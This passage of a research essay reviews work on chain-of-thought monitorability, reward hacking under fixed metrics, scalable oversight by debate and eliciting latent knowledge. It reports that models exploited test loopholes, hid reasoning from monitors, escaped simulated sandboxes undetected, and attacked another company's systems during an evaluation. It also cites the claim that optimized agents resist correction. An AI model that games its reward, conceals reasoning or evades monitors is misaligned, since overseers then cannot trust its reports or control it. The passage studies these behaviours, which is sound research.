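Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, describe the company's continuing commitment to avoid the risk by not directly optimizing the reasoning of its leading models. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally optimized this reasoning in some training runs. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that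 this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when only its outputs are rewarded, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz's rule therefore reduces the pressure on the reasoning but does not remove it.

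In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict which rewards do damage. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning, then, before training, classify how the two relate.

| Relationship | Output reward | Reasoning reward | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Correct answer to a calculation | Correct intermediate steps | Improves |
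| Orthogonal | Correct answer | Reasoning in English | No effect |
| In conflict | Passing tests, even by cheating | No mention of cheating | Gets worse |

Experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards make reasoning less useful for monitoring, and showed that such rewards are hard to optimize. This suggests that a ban on all rewards for reasoning is too broad. A developer could reasonably reward clear intermediate steps without penalizing suspicious ones.

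The lie-detector experiment has the same kind of conflict, although its detector reads activations. The raters reward an undetected lie more than the truth, while the detector penalizes the lies it catches. If the raters could recognize lies well enough to score every lie below the truth, the conflict would disappear, but the detector would then be unnecessary. Developers also have to classify the reward correctly before training begins. A developer who doesn't know that a set of tests rewards cheating could classify the reward as orthogonal when it is in conflict.

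## Whether a fixed metric can survive a more capable optimizer

A fixed metric is chosen before training and not revised as the system improves. The argument that no such metric can survive starts from the fact that no score measures everything developers value. A more capable system is better at finding ways to raise the score, including ways that sacrifice what the score leaves out. The evaluators stay the same, so at some level of capability the system should find a bad way to raise the score that they can't recognize as bad.

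People who make this argument may mean any of these claims:

- Fixed metrics fail eventually. With enough capability or optimization, a higher score stops bringing more of the property.
- Fixed metrics fail within the pressure that developers actually apply.
- Fixed metrics fail dangerously, so that people end up worse off than if nobody had optimized the metric.

A metric that eventually fails under optimization may not fail in likely uses, and one that does may not fail dangerously. For example, a reward model might break only when used to pick the best of a billion answers, which a developer is unlikely to do. A score that makes a chatbot slightly too wordy fails within ordinary training, but the failure isn't dangerous.

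### Effort leaves the unmeasured dimension

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the argument into mathematical form. They adapted a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees whose pay depends on only some of their tasks. Their model has five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
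3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each tool that an AI agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools, because the agent can combine two tools well or badly.

Effort on any dimension raises its quality, with diminishing returns. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension the following weight:

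measured dimension: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is how much the developers value the dimension, r is how much the score rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score, rather than the developers' goals, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove from the first four axioms that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and usually puts in less. The total value is therefore below the best the same effort could achieve.

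Suppose a chatbot has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which the score measures, and candour about its doubts, which the score doesn't measure. The developers value both equally (w = 1), the score rewards accuracy at the same rate (r = 1), and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The chatbot divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the two weights.

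| λ | Effort on accuracy | Effort on candour | Total value | Loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | None |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 23% |

A more capable chatbot with 400 units would score twice as high on both dimensions in every row. At λ = 0.5, its candour would be 8.9, above the 7.1 that the weaker chatbot gets under the ideal split. So in this model, greater capability lowers neither score. The theorem proves only a loss relative to an ideal system with the same resources, which is much weaker than any of the three claims above and does not show that the outcome would be catastrophic.

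The proof also requires the score to give no weight to at least one thing the developers value. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that a finite signal can't carry all the information about quality. But a score can reward every dimension of quality without carrying all that information. A single number equal to accuracy plus candour would not reveal either one, yet a chatbot that maximized it would choose the ideal split between them. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a constitutive metric within that metric's domain. Wang and Huang accept that their result doesn't apply when the evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification can, but consider this unrealistic for general AI. That is a reasonable judgment about practice, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

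They also propose a "distortion index", the system's weight on a dimension divided by the developers' weight. They assume that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, which is wrong because only the comparison between dimensions matters. If the score rewarded accuracy at half the developers' rate and λ were 0.5, accuracy would have an index of 0.75 but get 69 units of effort instead of the ideal 50. The index can still help a developer compare dimensions that matter equally.

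### Coverage shrinks as tools multiply

By the fifth axiom, an agent with T tools has at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs that interact. Suppose every pair interacts, and the developers can afford three checks per tool. With 5 tools, their 15 checks cover all 15 dimensions. With 20 tools they cover 60 of 210, or 29%, and with 100 tools they cover 300 of 5,050, or 6%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

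They conclude that reward hacking then gets worse without limit, but this doesn't follow from the axioms. The next table extends the chatbot example to many equally valued dimensions, with λ at 0.5. In the middle column, the score rewards each measured dimension at the same rate as before. In the last column, the total reward stays constant, so each measured dimension gets a larger share as coverage shrinks.

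| Share of dimensions measured | Loss, constant reward per measured dimension | Loss, constant total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

A score that covers almost nothing and carries little weight does almost no harm, because it redirects little effort. The last column is probably closer to practice, since developers often rescale a reward to a standard size regardless of what it covers. The worry about tools is therefore sound for heavily weighted scores. Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody scores.

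Wang and Huang's most alarming claim is a conjecture that there is a capability threshold beyond which a system starts to undermine its own evaluation. Below the threshold, the system only shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers. Above it, the system gains more from making its work harder to evaluate than from doing more work, and further gains in capability may lower the total value. Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have only a partial argument for such a threshold.

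### What other impossibility arguments assume about capability

*Take Goodhart Seriously* reaches a stronger conclusion. It argues that training never fully achieves even a perfect objective, because data, model size and computing time are finite, and that the objective is also imperfect, because nobody can state human preferences exactly. Developers therefore can't know how the resulting errors are distributed, or where further optimization will start to do harm. The paper calls harmful optimization a "plausible default". It adds that AI agents under strong optimization will tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and that people can't contain them beyond some level of capability. It recommends a principled limit on optimization.

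Not knowing how large a metric's errors can get isn't evidence that they are large enough to reverse the benefit of optimizing it. Developers who can't predict the point where further optimization starts to do harm might still detect it during training with a gold measurement. But this works only while the gold measurement remains hard to fool, and a more capable system might be able to fool it.

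In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that a fixed metric fails dangerously when a capable agent optimizes it. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy that exactly maximizes a proxy. The developers fix this proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the developers' wishes. The lower is roughly the value that results when a very capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective.

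An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the developers' true preferences if the result is to be safe:

information ≥ D/p.

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the safety threshold as its chance of heads and the other with approximately the baseline, so D grows as the threshold rises further above the baseline. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p matters because developers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

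If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. That size is practical, although meeting the minimum wouldn't guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, but they assume that identifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes, which would be true only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare. The conclusion depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but it still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another.

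| Work | Assumption about the metric | Assumption about capability | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Huang | It ignores something the developers value | Any finite amount of effort | Some loss against the ideal |
| *Take Goodhart Seriously* | It is inexact, with errors nobody can characterize | Optimization continues until people can't contain the system | Harm and loss of control are the plausible default |
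| Marklund and colleagues | It is fixed, scores only outcomes, and contains too little information | The agent knows its environment and maximizes perfectly | Results fall below a safety threshold |

None of the three shows that a metric will fail under the amount of optimization pressure developers apply. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information developers can supply, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount beats a policy chosen in ignorance, provided such policies aren't all equally good. Their proof doesn't specify that amount. They also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, but their theorem doesn't cover this.

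The unhackability theorems described earlier don't involve capability at all, so they can't fill this gap. Only experiments can.

### Whether more capable models game their metrics more

The clearest sign of a capability threshold for exploiting a flawed metric comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained coding models on a test score with deliberate loopholes. The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up exploiting the loopholes 8% of the time, compared with 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. They call this pattern "threshold-like". The larger models clearly exploited the same metric more often, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise.

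Beigi and colleagues also questioned the 14-billion-parameter model directly during training to track what it could do. At around step 27, it began to assess whether solutions were correct; at step 47, to predict what the tests would accept; and at step 103, to explain how a wrong solution could pass. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164, so a developer who watched only for cheating would have seen little for most of that time.

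Repairing the metric late did not undo this learning. When the researchers switched to a reliable score, the cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes. After they restored the flawed score, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps. When they instead closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third.

Other evidence suggests that scale has no simple effect. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in stronger coding agents, though even the strongest had some gap. Training may matter more than size. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its evaluation in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. They decline to infer any general effect of scale from differences between models.

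Difficulty may explain part of the conflict. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began during training when the true reward levelled off or started to fall. Models may therefore game a metric mainly when they can no longer raise it honestly. If so, greater ability would reduce gaming on familiar tasks and move it to harder ones. But *Countdown-Code* also found less cheating on a harder set of programming problems, perhaps because cheating was harder there too.

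Scale also made little difference to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two language models. But those models probably weren't reasoning about how their evaluator worked, whereas current agents do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation, and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. One incident doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that agents may act on the evaluation itself, as Wang and Huang's conjecture requires.

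### Capable models are harder to watch

A decline in the property a metric is meant to measure does less damage if developers notice it, so it matters whether they can still see what a capable system is doing. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that this is getting harder. It found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

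*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

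In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the models were told to escape, the test measures how well they can do so undetected and doesn't estimate how often they would try unprompted.

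OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue. Better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without writing, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but a developer who uses a monitor as the gold-standard measurement still can't assume that it will work as well on the next model.

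### Metrics that grow with the system

If fixed evaluators fall behind, developers could try to improve the evaluator along with the system. Making the evaluator larger isn't enough. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a reward model. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Developers could instead retrain the evaluator against the system, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

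*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes debate, which uses a model's own ability to check it. Two copies of the model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Because both debaters are the same model, the opponent gets better at exposing false arguments as the model gets better at constructing them.

Adding up a long list of numbers illustrates how a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system. Suppose a model states the total of 1,048,576 numbers, but the judge has time for only a few additions.

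1. The model states the total of each half of the list.
2. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the claimed total.
3. The opponent chooses the half that it thinks is wrong.
4. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single number remains, and the judge looks that number up.

If the original total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every stage, so an able opponent can always trace the error to a single number. The judge needs to do only 20 additions and one look-up instead of more than a million additions.

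Irving and colleagues described the general promise of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears one argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

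The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge is right about each small step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how the first assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which half of the argument to examine. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the steps. The judge is still a fixed evaluator, and both debaters could still exploit a weakness that makes it believe false steps.

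Experiments support debate most strongly when the judge lacks information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated highest. This made the judges more accurate, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law suggests. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could trust those quotations. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks where the judge had all the information but was less able than the debaters, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

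*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The paper studies chains of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and estimates the chance of success across a 400-point gap in general ability. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins an ordinary contest about 9% of the time.

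| Oversight task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated war game | 9.4% |

Debate held up much better than the other tasks, but it still fails nearly half the time, which is too often for a safe target. The estimates come from curves fitted to game results, and none of the stronger models was trained against its overseer. AISI's sandbox results support the same conclusion, at least for monitors that see only actions. Peer prediction is a partial exception because it sometimes worked better with a much weaker expert.

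### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a well-run debate rewards whatever convinces the judge. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu isolated this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might detect that the diamond was gone, while the people watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

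The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward the reporter when it agrees with evaluators who have studied the footage. At least two kinds of reporter can earn that reward: one that honestly reports what the internal state indicates, and one that predicts what the evaluators will believe.

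| Situation | Evaluators believe | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Present | Present | Present |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera deceived | Present | Stolen | Present |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters score perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If 1% of the data come from the third, the honest reporter scores 99% and the other scores 100%. Training then favours the wrong reporter, and harder optimization makes it more likely to be selected. Better evaluators would catch more thefts, but the problem recurs wherever the system represents something the evaluators don't understand.

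This is how capability most threatens a fixed metric. A weak system may have no accurate picture of its evaluators, so reporting what it has learned is the easier way to score well. A strong one can model both the vault and the people watching it. The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows a small version of this change. They repeatedly gave the model the same set of wrong solutions that passed the flawed tests. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. Over the same period, it cheated more and more. The model had learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones that would pass the tests, but the reward depended only on passing.

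Developers can test a reporter by staging thefts that deceive the evaluators but not the developers. If the reporter outputs "present" in those cases, it is predicting what the evaluators believe. If it outputs "stolen", it might be honest, or it might have detected the staging and be predicting what the developers believe instead.
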